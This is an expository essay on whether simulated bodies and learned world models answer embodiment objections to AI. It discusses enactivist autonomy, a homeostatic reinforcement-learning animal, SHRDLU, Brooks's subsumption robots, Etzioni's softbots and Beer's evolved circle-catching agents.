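# Whether learned world models and simulated bodies answer embodiment objections

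## What embodiment objections demand and what a simulated agent is

The embodiment objection is the claim that a system cannot have a mind, or at least general intelligence, without a suitable body acting in a world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an influential early version of it in 1972 against programs that manipulated symbols according to rules, and it has since spread through philosophy, cognitive science and robotics. Enactivists, who hold that cognition is the activity by which a self-maintaining being makes sense of its surroundings, require that the system have something at stake as well as a body. AI researchers have built many systems that seem to bear on the objection. Some evolve or train bodies inside a physics simulator, a hand-written program that computes how bodies move and collide. Others learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next, usually given the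 agent's action, and several recent ones generate whole scenes after training on video. Whether any of these systems answers the objection depends on the version, because its defenders require different things.

### A simulated animal that can starve

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, describe a simulated animal with four legs and eight joints. It moves around a walled arena in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, among ten red and ten blue food balls. The animal has two nutrient levels, one for each colour. In the simplest version, both fall a little at every time step, and reaching a ball raises the level for that colour by 0.1. The animal "dies" if either level leaves the range from −1 to 1, through starvation or overeating. At the chosen rate of loss, an animal that started with both levels at zero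 and never ate would last about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes of simulated time.

The animal learns by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, here 69 numbers from its sensors, and responds with an action, here eight torques, one per joint. The simulator computes how the torques affect the body and supplies the next observation. The agent also receives a reward, a single number that scores the step. The observation usually shows only part of the world's state. This animal senses only the nearest ball of each colour in each of twenty directions, up to five metres away. A policy is the rule for choosing actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task,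 to a probability distribution over the next action. Here the policy is a neural network, which training adjusts to raise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R(t)$, where $R(t)$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, which here comes at death or after 60,000 steps. The next episode begins with the nutrient levels back near zero.

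Nobody programmed the animal to walk. Its reward is 100 times the reduction in $d$, the squared distance of the two nutrient levels from their set point of zero, minus small penalties for tilting and for using force. If the red level is at zero and the blue level at −0.5, eating a blue ball reduces $d$ from 0.25 to 0.16, for a reward of 9 before penalties. Eating the same ball with both levels at zero gives a reward of −1. Food lies elsewhere in the arena, so to collect reward the network has to learn how to move the legs and which colour to head for. The trained animals learned both, and headed for the colour they were short of.

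The animal moves, forages, regulates its diet and can die if it does so badly. It is not obvious what a critic could still find missing. Enactivists begin their answer with a much simpler creature.

### Autonomy, precariousness and sense-making

A bacterium swimming towards sugar moves in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration around it has risen over the last few seconds, so on the whole it drifts towards the source. The sugar feeds its metabolism, which builds the swimming motor, the metabolism's own enzymes and the membrane that holds those enzymes together.

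Enactivists call a network like this autonomous because its processes produce and sustain one another and so mark off an individual from its surroundings. (An "autonomous vehicle" is autonomous only in the sense that it has no driver.) The network is also precarious, because its processes would stop if the system did not keep renewing them. A bacterium falls apart if its metabolism stops for good, whereas a parked car stays intact and can be started again.

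A system in this condition engages in sense-making. Sugar is food for a bacterium because it helps keep the bacterium going, and the bacterium regulates its swimming accordingly. Nothing in sugar's chemistry makes it food. De Jesus lays out the reasoning in *Making Sense of (Autopoietic) Enactive Embodiment*, a sympathetic critique. A precarious system has to regulate its dealings with its environment or perish, so its encounters can go well or badly by a standard that comes from the system itself. That standard gives it a point of view from which things have value. Enactivists identify cognition with sense-making.

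Outsiders resist the last step. De Jesus asks what connects a form of organisation to subjectivity and meaning. One can grant that sugar is good for a bacterium, much as oil is good for an engine, without granting that anything matters to the bacterium. An enactivist would reply that the engine's need for oil is its owner's need, since the engine does nothing to maintain itself. That reply shows that the bacterium's need is its own, but not yet that the need comes with a point of view.

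### Four demands that come apart

Embodiment objections involve four separate demands. Coupling requires that the agent's actions and what it senses continuously affect each other. Contact requires that the agent deal with the real world, not a stand-in for it. Relevance requires that the agent discover or create what matters in a situation, without a designer fixing it beforehand. Stakes requires that the agent's continued existence depend on how it acts.

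A system can meet one of these demands without meeting the rest. A bomb-disposal robot under remote control has plenty of contact with the real world, but a human operator closes the loop between its camera and its wheels and decides what matters, so the robot has no autonomy in either sense. A program that learns to play a video game closes its own loop, because its moves change what appears on the screen and the screen affects its next move, but the game world is a stand-in for the real one.

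Coupling and contact together are not enough for relevance. De Jesus gives the example of a robot that picks up empty cans. It senses and acts in a real room, but a designer decided that it should pick up cans, and the robot has no standard of its own by which gripping one is a success. The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo has made the same objection to robots in general.

Stakes and relevance are also separable. A drone that steers badly in a gale will crash and break, so its continued existence depends on how it acts, but an engineer may have written every rule that keeps it in the air. The reverse requires an imagined case, such as a program with secure backups that came to pursue interests nobody had given it. The drone also shows that stakes, so defined, is a weaker condition than precariousness, because a drone remains a drone when it is switched off and left on a shelf.

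Because the demands vary independently, ranking systems by how "embodied" they are overall is a mistake. Zhu and Cai (2026) make a similar argument about AI agents in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. They treat an agent's delegated authority, persistence over time and coupling to an environment as independent dimensions, and argue that a single scale of autonomy hides the most important differences.

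The simulated animal clearly has coupling and clearly lacks contact. Whether it has relevance is harder to settle. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) separates the question of whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether the criteria for that evaluation come from the agent. On its account, a reinforcement-learning agent does evaluate its behaviour, over long stretches of time as well as moment by moment, but the reward function that supplies the criteria comes from outside. Yoshida and colleagues would say that their design narrows this gap, because they compute the reward from the animal's internal state, while most of the field places it in the environment. This is a real difference from a game score, but the researchers still chose the set point and the rate of loss, and they gave the animal distance sensors that detect only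 the red and blue food in the arena.

One could object that bacteria didn't choose their set points either, since those came from evolution. The distinction is better based on how a need affects the body. A starving organism weakens because food supplies both its energy and the material its body is made of. The simulated animal's nutrient levels are used in the observation, the reward and the test for death, but they don't affect the mechanics of its legs, which can push as hard when a level is −0.9 as when it is zero.

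This is true of one design, not of simulation in general. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) includes a grid-world experiment in which agents can move only while their energy is above zero. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) lists many other ways to make a simulated agent depend on its condition, such as scaling its strength by its energy, wearing out its joints, blurring its sensors as damage accumulates, and lesioning its policy. A critic can still say that adding such dependencies, however many, only makes the model of a need more detailed and does not give the agent an actual need.

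As for stakes, the animal's death ends the episode, and another starts with the same network. Training ran for 500 rounds of up to 300,000 steps each, for a total of up to 87 days of simulated time. The network persisted through every death, and nothing in the arena could damage it.

### Simulator, world model, video generator, agent

We can't say whether "the simulated animal" has or lacks something without knowing which part of the set-up is the animal. People discussing this tend to conflate four different things.

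| | Input | Output | Origin of its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | The state of some bodies and the forces on them | Their next state | Programmers write them, from the equations of mechanics |
| World model used for planning | What an agent has observed, plus an action it might take | A prediction of what follows | Training on records of actions and their results |
| Video generator | A text description or some earlier frames | Plausible further frames | Training on video |
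| Agent | Observations, often with a task | An action | Training, evolution or a programmer |

In Zhu's notation, the world moves from one state to the next according to $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at time $t$. A simulator is a hand-written version of this expression and a world model is a learned one, which often predicts observations or a compressed summary of them because the true state is hidden. The agent's policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, chooses an action given the history $h_t$ and the task $g$, and the simulator or world model produces the consequences. A plain video generator has no $a_t$. It learns what tends to come next, so it can't be used to compare two courses of action.

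Rafiee and Sutton illustrate the difference with a borrowed example of a system that has learned the regularities of traffic lights. It may predict green, yellow and red perfectly, but what it has learned is no help when the light breaks down or someone has to stop the traffic.

The field uses these terms much more loosely than the table does. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is or should predict. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that people apply the name to video systems that don't represent action or reward, and proposes separating models that predict the results of actions from those that only generate realistic sensory data. Fortune (2026) quoted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li complaining that the same name covers a video model with physically impossible flames and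 a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully. In World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), she sorts the models by function. Renderers produce images, simulators track how a world changes, and planners select actions. Her simulators include learned ones, but "physics simulator" here always means a hand-written one.

Some systems fit several rows of the table. Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning system, learns a world model and then trains its policy on sequences the model predicts. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates video frame by frame in response to navigation commands, which puts it between a video generator and a simulator. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can generate video, predict the results of actions or output actions, depending on how users configure it.

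Even so, the four demands apply only to agents. As Zhu and Cai point out, a world model may generate convincing surroundings for an agent without containing any agent that pursues a goal, and it makes no sense to ask whether such a model has stakes. The starving animal is a simple example, with only a simulator and a policy. Its body is a set of variables in the simulator that the policy reads and acts on. It involves no video generator, and no world model either, because its learning method is "model-free", meaning that it improves the policy without learning to predict the world.

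### Necessary bodies and useful ones

How much a simulated body could achieve, even in principle, depends on why one wants a body. Engineers want one for practical reasons. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) gives two, interacting with the physical world and winning users' trust. It counts any system with a visual, virtual or physical form as embodied, including an on-screen avatar. By this definition, the simulated animal is indisputably embodied.

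De Jesus calls a more philosophical version of this attitude the mechanistic approach. It holds that thinking can spread across brain, body and surroundings, but it treats the body as just one of the places where thinking happens. The philosopher Andy Clark holds that a body matters to cognition because of its functional role. A steam engine's governor regulates speed with a pair of spinning iron balls, and an electronic controller can do the same job with a chip. On the functional view, both are equally regulators. If bodies matter in this way, a simulated body that plays the same role is as good as a real one. Experiments can settle whether a simulated body does play that role, for instance by moving a policy from the simulator to a physical robot.

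Other views make the body necessary, though for different reasons. Sensorimotor theorists hold that perceiving means having mastered how one's movements change one's sensations, such as the rightward shift of the scene when the eyes move left. That mastery requires a body of a particular shape, but it is not clear that the body must be physical. When the simulated animal turns, its readings of the food balls move around its twenty sectors in a lawful way, and its policy has to exploit that. A simulated body may therefore meet much of what the sensorimotor theory requires.

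A simulated body is a much weaker answer to the enactive theory, which holds that the body is the source of meaning because it produces and maintains itself. An animal simulated in MuJoCo has no process that maintains its body. The computer recalculates its limbs at every step, whether or not it eats, until the code ends the episode.

Christov-Moore and colleagues take a position between these. They argue that robust generalisation, and care for others, arise from being vulnerable and mortal, and they define both conditions in reinforcement learning terms, so that a system can meet them by degrees. By their definition, even an ordinary simulated agent has "a formal level of embodiment", because events in its world change its policy, although they usually can't change its sensors, its possible actions or its learning algorithm. Because their thesis concerns what agents will be able to do,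 simulations can provide evidence for or against it. Simulations can also provide evidence about the half of the embodiment objection that concerns general intelligence. An agent that had only ever had a simulated body, and that coped with whatever it met in the real world, would be strong evidence against that half. Enactivists could accept that result and still deny that the agent had a mind.

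## Micro-worlds and robots without internal models, 1972 to 1993

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that took typed English instructions about a simulated table of coloured blocks and pyramids. A user might tell it to find a block taller than the one in the simulated gripper and put it in the box. The program would work out what "one" and "it" referred to, clear away anything on top of the block and make the move. Afterwards it could answer questions about why it had taken each step. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, called such a restricted domain a micro-world. They hoped that researchers could enrich these domains and eventually join them into something like ordinary understanding.

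Dreyfus (1981), in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation*, argued that micro-worlds could not be extended into an understanding of the everyday world, because a micro-world is not a small piece of it. SHRDLU, for example, accepted the statement that the user owned the blocks that were not red, and could then answer questions about what the user owned. But Dreyfus repeated a point made by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, that the program determined ownership by checking for a label. Someone who understands ownership knows how people come to own things, what a receipt is for and why people ask before moving someone else's box. None of that exists on the simulated table, and a programmer can't add it one item at a time, because understanding receipts requires understanding shops and money, which in turn requires understanding promises, theft and the law.

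Dreyfus argued that smaller worlds, such as the world of business or of the theatre, are elaborations of the everyday world and presuppose it. An actor who joins a company already knows what doors, quarrels and embarrassment are. A micro-world lacks that background and contains only the features its designer gave it, so Dreyfus called micro-worlds "isolated meaningless domains". Winograd had decided that almost nothing mattered on the table except colour, shape, size and position. His program never had to work out what mattered, so its success is not evidence that it could.

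In a later lecture, Dreyfus (1998) described micro-worlds as areas where the solution does not depend on common-sense knowledge. To show what they leave out, he gave the example of a children's story about a birthday, which may depend on the rule that someone who already has a toy won't want a second one. The rule fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have exceptions too, since a child can have too many marbles.

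This is a good argument against extrapolating from SHRDLU, but it is weaker as a proof that no machine could have common sense, because it concerns systems whose designers write down in advance what counts. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart more or less conceded this. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* describes researchers turning to neural networks after twenty years without a solution to the common-sense problem, and names Winograd among those who abandoned AI altogether.

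### Sense, model, plan, act

The objection also applies to most robots of the 1970s and early 1980s that operated in real rooms, because their control programs reduced the room to a simplified model. A sensing stage turned camera or sonar readings into this model, which was roughly a list of named objects and their positions. A planning stage then used the model to search for a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal, and a final stage executed the sequence. Information flowed one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors.

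The best-known examples are Shakey, built at the Stanford Research Institute, and the Stanford Cart. Brooks notes in *Intelligence without reason* (1991) that both robots relied on computers too big to carry on board and worked in surroundings that mostly stayed still. The Cart covered about a metre every ten to fifteen minutes.

The robot is slow because it can't move until every stage has run. The first and hardest stage is to build a general description of the scene, even when the next move depends on very little of it. Planning also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. The robot is brittle partly because a vision error passes into the model and then into the plan. The plan also goes out of date if someone moves a chair while the planner is working. The frame problem adds to the brittleness, because a program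 that reasons from explicit statements can't assume anything they leave out, even that opening a door leaves the walls where they were.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought faster computers alone would not solve the problem. In a classic planning puzzle, a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb on it to reach them, and the program receives a description of the world in terms of boxes, bananas and "aboveness". In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) points out that a system deciding whether the bananas are rotten would need a quite different description, so the right description depends on the task. This is close to Dreyfus's complaint about micro-worlds, since whoever chooses the model's vocabulary has already done part of the thinking.

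### Genghis and Herbert

Brooks instead divided the control program into layers, each of which runs from sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, however simple. In this subsumption architecture, the builder gets one layer working on the real robot, leaves it unchanged and adds another on top.

The layers consist of small finite-state machines, each with a handful of internal states, a few registers that hold the latest message received, and timers. A new layer affects an older one by tapping into its wires. It can inhibit an output, which blocks the messages on that wire, or suppress an input, which replaces the messages with its own. Either effect lasts two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so a higher layer has to keep sending messages to keep control. When it stops, the lower layer takes over again.

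Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, had twelve motors, twelve force sensors, six infrared sensors, a tilt sensor and two whiskers. Its layers, in the order Brooks gives them, enabled it to:

1. stand up;
2. walk, without any sensing;
3. let its legs give way to uneven ground, using the force sensors;
4. lift a leg over an obstacle, again using the force sensors;
5. switch off the yielding in some circumstances, using the tilt sensor;
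6. lift its feet over obstacles that the whiskers touched;
7. detect people by their infrared radiation, and walk only when someone was there;
8. change the backswing of some of its legs according to where the radiation came from, so that it followed the person.

Genghis kept no record of where it was. It did not even record the position of a whole leg, because different parts of its network drove the separate motors of each leg. To an onlooker, Genghis appeared to be following someone, but no component represented a person or the goal of following one.

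Herbert was more ambitious. It wandered around the offices of the MIT laboratory and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its modules did not send messages to one another. A laser system that recognised can-like shapes steered the robot until its arm was in front of a can, but it did not signal to the arm that a can was there. The arm's modules monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and closing the hand made the arm retract.

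Each of Herbert's actions depended on the state of the world and not on the action before it, so a person could hand the robot a can and it would carry on from there. The planning robots had no comparable robustness. But the same design presumably meant that Herbert's hand would have closed on a stapler as readily as on a can.

Both robots had coupling and contact, which SHRDLU lacked at least in part because its loop was closed only inside a simulation. Brooks distrusted robots that existed only in simulation. But as with De Jesus's can-collecting robot, the designers had decided what was relevant, including which behaviour should take priority in a conflict. Dreyfus later made this objection himself. He welcomed Brooks's approach as an advance, but complained that the robots respond only to fixed features of their surroundings, whatever the context.

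### "The world is its own best model"

Brooks argued in 1990 that "the world is its own best model" because it is "always exactly up to date" and contains every detail there is to know. He added that the robot must sense the world "appropriately and often enough".

Dreyfus had made a similar claim in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). When we are at home in the world, he held, the meaningful objects we live among are the world itself, not a model stored in the mind or brain. He was drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and describing human experience. Someone writing a letter already encounters the desk and pen as things for writing, without first having to represent them and then attach a use to them. Brooks was giving advice on how to build robots, and in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he denied that Heidegger had inspired it. A robot can use the world as its model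 in Brooks's sense without anything in the world being meaningful to it in Dreyfus's sense.

The slogan also runs together three claims that need separate support.

One claim is that it is better to look again than to consult an internal copy. Herbert is good evidence for this where a reliable cue is easy to detect, such as wheels that have stopped or an interrupted beam. Much of the difficulty is in sensing "appropriately". David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist sympathetic to the project, observed that finding such cues is one of the designer's hardest problems.

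Another objection to internal models is that they go out of date, as any stored description of a changing place does. This is a problem for robots that build a model once and then act on it for ten minutes, but not for robots that keep correcting their models. Some things, such as walls, also rarely change.

Brooks's boldest claim is that intelligence needs no representation. Neither the fact that internal models go out of date nor the advantages of sensing the world directly can establish that. Brooks usually stated the claim more cautiously than his titles suggest. In the 1990 paper, he wrote that the need for *traditional symbolic* representations "fades".

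Toto, a robot from his own laboratory, shows why the caution was wise. It had twelve sonars and a compass, and it wandered along walls and corridors. When it recognised a new landmark, an unused behaviour module allocated itself to that landmark, and links formed between the modules for neighbouring places. A person sent Toto somewhere by pressing a button. Activation then spread along the links from the goal's module and guided the robot from one landmark to the next. Later additions let Toto predict the next landmark, so that it could recover after getting lost.

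Toto's map guides the robot towards places its sensors can't reach. Brooks stresses that the map has no central data structure, because its nodes are active parts of the controller, but this concerns only how Toto stores it. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, he accepts that it is still a map, and lists representations, expectations, plans and goals among the things his newer robots use.

Robots without internal models have another limit, which better sensing can't remove. They can sense the current state of the world, but to find out what an action would do, they have to try it, which is dangerous near a cliff. Much of the case for internal models rests on this limit, and results from agents trained since 2018 inside models they have learned bear on it directly.

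### Tea, coffee cups and next year's holiday

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) asked how far the approach could go. He took Brooks's position to be that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts, and he accepted a surprising amount of it. In a jigsaw puzzle, a piece that fits never spoils a later move, so a player with a trained eye can finish without planning. Kirsh calls such activity situationally determined. It can succeed without planning when perception supplies enough local cues and no action has irreversibly bad consequences later.

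He then listed activities that fail this test. People have to predict what others will do, take precautions against things they can't yet see, follow advice or a recipe framed from someone else's point of view, solve problems such as how much paper a parcel needs, and do creative things that nothing in their surroundings prompts, such as talking. In his example of making tea, pouring and stirring may need no more than a mobile robot's reflexes, but someone has to make sure there are enough cups for the guests and arrange them on the tray so that they stay in place on the walk to the parlour.

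Kirsh also doubted that skills would transfer. A controller tuned to a coke can's red streak and shiny curve doesn't help with a coffee cup. The engineer can add another layer for cups, and another for flyswatters, but then only the engineer recognizes what these tasks have in common. A representation that leaves out the superficial differences would let the robot use that similarity. This seems to me his strongest point, because it concerns the method's efficiency and doesn't depend on showing that any single task is impossible without concepts.

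Brooks answered doubts about whether his approach would scale by appealing to evolution. Single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that moving and sensing in a changing world is the hard part, and that reasoning and language are fairly simple once those abilities are in place. Kirsh drew the opposite conclusion from the speed of recent human progress, arguing that people advanced quickly because concepts and language let them store what they learned and pass it on. The timeline doesn't settle the dispute because elapsed time is a poor measure of difficulty. The billion years before photosynthesis, for example, are no evidence of how hard it is to see. Brooks also argued that robots with good physical grounding outperformed robots that relied on symbols. This was true of getting around a building,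 but nobody had compared the two kinds of robot on tasks such as making tea.

Brooks and Stein (1993) tried to go further in *Building Brains for Bodies*, proposing a system with vision, hearing and hands that would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experiences. The resulting humanoid robot, Cog, never got as far as the abstract tasks they had in mind.

In *Doing without representing?* (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave the problem its lasting name. They call a task "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, or if it requires sensitivity to a property with no consistent physical sign. Planning next year's holiday is a task of the first kind, because the events being planned can't be sensed yet. Picking out the valuable objects in a room is a task of the second kind, because a banknote, a violin and a signed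 photograph have no shape or colour in common. In both cases, it seems that something inside the agent must stand in for what the senses can't supply. On this view, the success of Genghis and Herbert doesn't show that minds can do without representations, because neither robot was given a task that required them.

Defenders of representation-free accounts reply that the argument relies too heavily on "seems to have to". They point out that people plan holidays with calendars, maps and conversation, all of which they can perceive, and that the lack of a worked-out alternative doesn't prove that none exists. The logical point is fair, but a calendar helps only someone who can understand a square on a page as a future day, and the defenders still need to explain that ability. Toto needed a map to deal with places it couldn't currently sense.

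### Rodney, an agent without a body

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted Brooks's demand for complete agents in real environments, but his *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposed "softbots" instead, software agents that operate in operating systems and databases. They are cheaper to build and experiment on, and they let researchers study planning without first solving computer vision.

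Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994), in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, describe a softbot called Rodney, presumably after Brooks. Its effectors are UNIX commands that change things, such as moving a file, and its sensors are commands that report things, such as listing a directory. A user gives it a goal, such as compressing at midnight every file that is larger than ten megabytes and has not changed for a week, and Rodney works out the steps.

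Rodney keeps an internal model, which becomes outdated because other people are constantly logging in and renaming files. The model is also incomplete, since no agent could know the name of every file on the network. So Rodney alternates between planning and looking. It can mark any fact as unknown, and when a plan depends on an unknown fact, it runs a command to find out.

The designers also had to distinguish finding something out from making it true. Otherwise, a softbot with the goal of finding a file called "core-dump" could succeed by renaming somebody's paper "core-dump", and if it then deleted the file of that name, the paper would be lost. Rodney is a small counterexample to the argument that agents should do without models because models go stale.

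Whether it also answers the embodiment objection depends on whether UNIX counts as the real world. Etzioni and colleagues insist that software environments are real, unlike simulated physical ones, and they have a point. Rodney has contact with the real world in the sense that its actions can affect people. If it deletes a paper, whoever wrote the paper loses it, whereas SHRDLU's blocks existed only for SHRDLU.

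Dreyfus's argument applies instead to how a file system is set up. Programmers have already given everything in it a name, a type and a list of permitted operations, so the agent does not have to work out what counts as an object. Etzioni and his colleagues count this as an advantage because it spares them sensory noise and the problem of representing liquids and shapes, which they regard as difficult but peripheral. Brooks thinks most of intelligence lies in coping with those things.

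## Evolved simulated agents and the gap between simulation and reality, 1991 to 2003

Some researchers of the 1990s shared Brooks's view that intelligence belongs to whole agents acting in their surroundings. Although Brooks distrusted simulated robots, these researchers did much of their work on agents that existed only in a computer. They had both philosophical and practical reasons.

A typical neural network of the 1980s turned a list of numbers that a researcher had prepared into another list, which the researcher then read as, say, the past tense of a verb. Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, argued that such a network means little on its own, because people supply all the meaning of its inputs and outputs. He proposed giving the network sensors and motors, so that its outputs change its next inputs. An output that turns the agent left then affects the agent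 whether or not anyone interprets it. The title of Cliff's manifesto, *Computational Neuroethology* (1990), refers to neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce animal behaviour.

Cliff (2003), in *Neuroethology, Computational*, counted some simulated agents in virtual worlds as autonomous agents, alongside animals and certain robots. He meant that they govern themselves and can coordinate perception and action for long periods in a complex and changing environment. This definition requires coupling with an environment, which a simulated body can supply. It doesn't require the agent to maintain itself, as autonomy in the enactive sense does.

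Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1993) argued in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* that designing a robot's controller by hand becomes prohibitively difficult as the robot grows more complex. They proposed artificial evolution instead, in which a computer generates a population of random controllers, scores each one on a task, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats the process many times. The designer still writes the scoring rule but no longer decides how the controller should get a high score.

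Evolution needs many tests, however, and real robots are slow. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Nick Jakobi (1997), also at Sussex, describes a small robot that took 65 hours to evolve the ability to move around without colliding, at 39 minutes for each of 100 generations. He adds that batteries run down, machines break under constant battering, and somebody has to put the robot back at its starting point. A simulation avoids these problems and can run faster than real time.

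### Falling circles and diamonds

Randall Beer, a computer scientist at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to study simulated agents for their own sake. In *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, Beer (2002) pointed out that there was no animal in which scientists could study brain, body and environment all at once. Just as physicists learned about motion by imagining planes without friction, he proposed to study "frictionless *brains*". The agents' behaviour had to be simple enough to analyse completely but still interesting to cognitive scientists, and he called such behaviour minimally cognitive.

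Beer's best-known agent, which he introduced in 1996 and analysed at length in 2003, catches circles and avoids diamonds. In the 1996 version, its world is a rectangle 400 units wide and 275 high. A single object falls straight down from the top, either a circle 30 units across or a diamond with sides of 30. The agent has a round body, also 30 units across, which can only slide left and right along the floor. Seven rays fan out upwards from the body, the outermost 30 degrees from the vertical, and each measures the distance to any object it meets.

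Each ray feeds one sensor neuron. The seven sensor neurons feed five interneurons, all connected to one another, and these feed two motor neurons. The difference between the two motor neurons' outputs sets the agent's speed and direction. Every neuron obeys the same equation:

$$\tau_i \dot{y}_i = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(y_j+\theta_j)\big) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

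Here $y_i$ is the neuron's level of activation and $\dot{y}_i$ is the rate at which it changes. The term $-y_i$ makes the activation decay towards zero when nothing else acts on it. The sum adds the influence of the other neurons. The function $\sigma$ converts neuron $j$'s activation into an output between 0 and 1. The bias $\theta_j$ sets where that output rises, and the gain $g_j$ sets how sharply. The weight $w_{ji}$ determines how strongly the output excites or inhibits neuron $i$. $I_i$ is the input from a ray, and is zero for neurons without one.

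The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds. If a neuron has no connections and a constant input, its activation moves towards the value of that input, covering about 63 per cent of the remaining distance in each period of length $\tau_i$. A neuron's activation therefore depends on its recent input as well as its current input. Together with the loops among the interneurons, this lets the network respond differently to the same view at different moments.

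Evolution sets each network's weights, biases, gains and time constants. Paul Fitzpatrick, then a student at MIT, re-ran the 1996 design in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, using a population of 100 candidate networks, each a list of real numbers. He made the left and right halves of every network mirror each other, which roughly halved the number of values to find. The program mutated a network by moving its list a random distance in a random direction, and it never combined two parents. A fully competent agent emerged after several thousand generations, and it coped well with objects that started at different distances to either side.

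As an object fell, Beer's 2003 agent moved from side to side several times before it settled underneath or moved away, a behavior Beer had not asked for. Zednik (2011), a philosopher who uses the agent as a test case for theories of explanation, describes how Beer accounted for this scanning.

Beer divided the system into two parts, the network with its body and the environment. For each position the object could have relative to the agent, he worked out the speed at which the agent would eventually settle if that view never changed. The resulting map has regions where the agent would end up moving towards the object and regions where it would end up moving away. During a trial the network never has time to settle, because the object keeps falling and the agent's movement keeps changing the view. So Beer drew the agent's actual paths over the map. An agent that is approaching the object and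 enters an "away" region will turn round if it stays there long enough for its speed to adjust, and will overshoot if it crosses too quickly. Scanning is a series of these reversals and overshoots, and circles and diamonds produce different series because their maps differ.

Beer concluded that the network alone does not really distinguish circles from diamonds. The distinction arises over time as the network interacts with its particular body and the world it evolved in. Zednik further concludes that the mechanism of discrimination extends beyond the brain. He relies on philosopher Carl Craver's principle that a mechanism includes all and only the things relevant to the phenomenon it explains. By the same principle, if the phenomenon is only how the network turns sensor readings into motor commands, the whole mechanism is inside the network, and Beer traced that part to the contributions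 of four of the five interneurons. Whether cognition extends into the world therefore depends partly on which phenomenon one calls cognition.

### Width, and what the agent knows

Beer's 1996 paper had left open whether the agent contained anything like a circle detector. Fitzpatrick tried to find out with his own agents, using simulation to run tests that no biologist could. He swapped a falling circle for a diamond, or the reverse, in mid-fall and found that the agent responded to the new shape only if the swap came early enough. He also gave one of the agent's seven rays the input from a circle while the other six received input from a diamond. Only two of the rays mattered much for telling the shapes apart.

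The agent told circles from diamonds by their width. A circle with a diameter of 30 is 30 units wide, but a diamond with sides of 30 is $30\sqrt{2}$, or about 42.4, units from corner to corner. When Fitzpatrick enlarged a circle to 42.4, the agent avoided it, and when he shrank a diamond to a width of 30, the agent caught it. Beer had speculated that the agents might be distinguishing smooth from pointed shapes. Every agent that Fitzpatrick evolved on Beer's specification measured width in some way, but he could not be sure that Beer's own agent did the same, since evolution may find a different strategy each time. When he made the two shapes equally wide, the agents he managed to evolve were not very robust.

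Every interneuron's activation correlated with the object's width, so correlation could not show which ones mattered. Fitzpatrick gave each interneuron a small "kick" at different moments. Kicks to two of them during a short sensitive period could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle, but the same kicks had little effect at other times. The sensitive period shifted with the object's distance, and a different pair of interneurons took over when the object fell on the agent's other side. He concluded that it was more sensible to describe this as a bifurcation, a point where a small difference sends a system down one of two paths, than as a representation of a shape.

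A defender of representations could reply that a state that varies with width and controls the agent's behavior is a representation, however briefly it lasts. Even if Fitzpatrick is right, we can infer little about harder tasks from his result. The agent's task isn't representation-hungry by Clark and Toribio's test, because the object stays above the agent throughout and its width is a consistent physical sign of its shape.

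The result matters more for the question of how a system finds what is relevant. Neither Beer nor Fitzpatrick told the network to attend to width, so evolution selected the relevant feature, a task SHRDLU never had to do. But the experimenters had built a world with one object in it and decided that circles were good and diamonds bad, so the agent only had to find a cue for a purpose they had already set. A later variant in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) made size the explicit criterion by requiring agents to catch small blocks and avoid large ones.

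Evolution also comes closer than one might expect to giving an agent something at stake. The network that controls Yoshida and colleagues' starving animal persists each time the animal dies. In an evolutionary run, a network that scores badly tends to lose its place to another and the numbers that define it are deleted, so its continued existence depends on how it acts. But the deletion happens between trials, and nothing in the agent's world corresponds to the threat.

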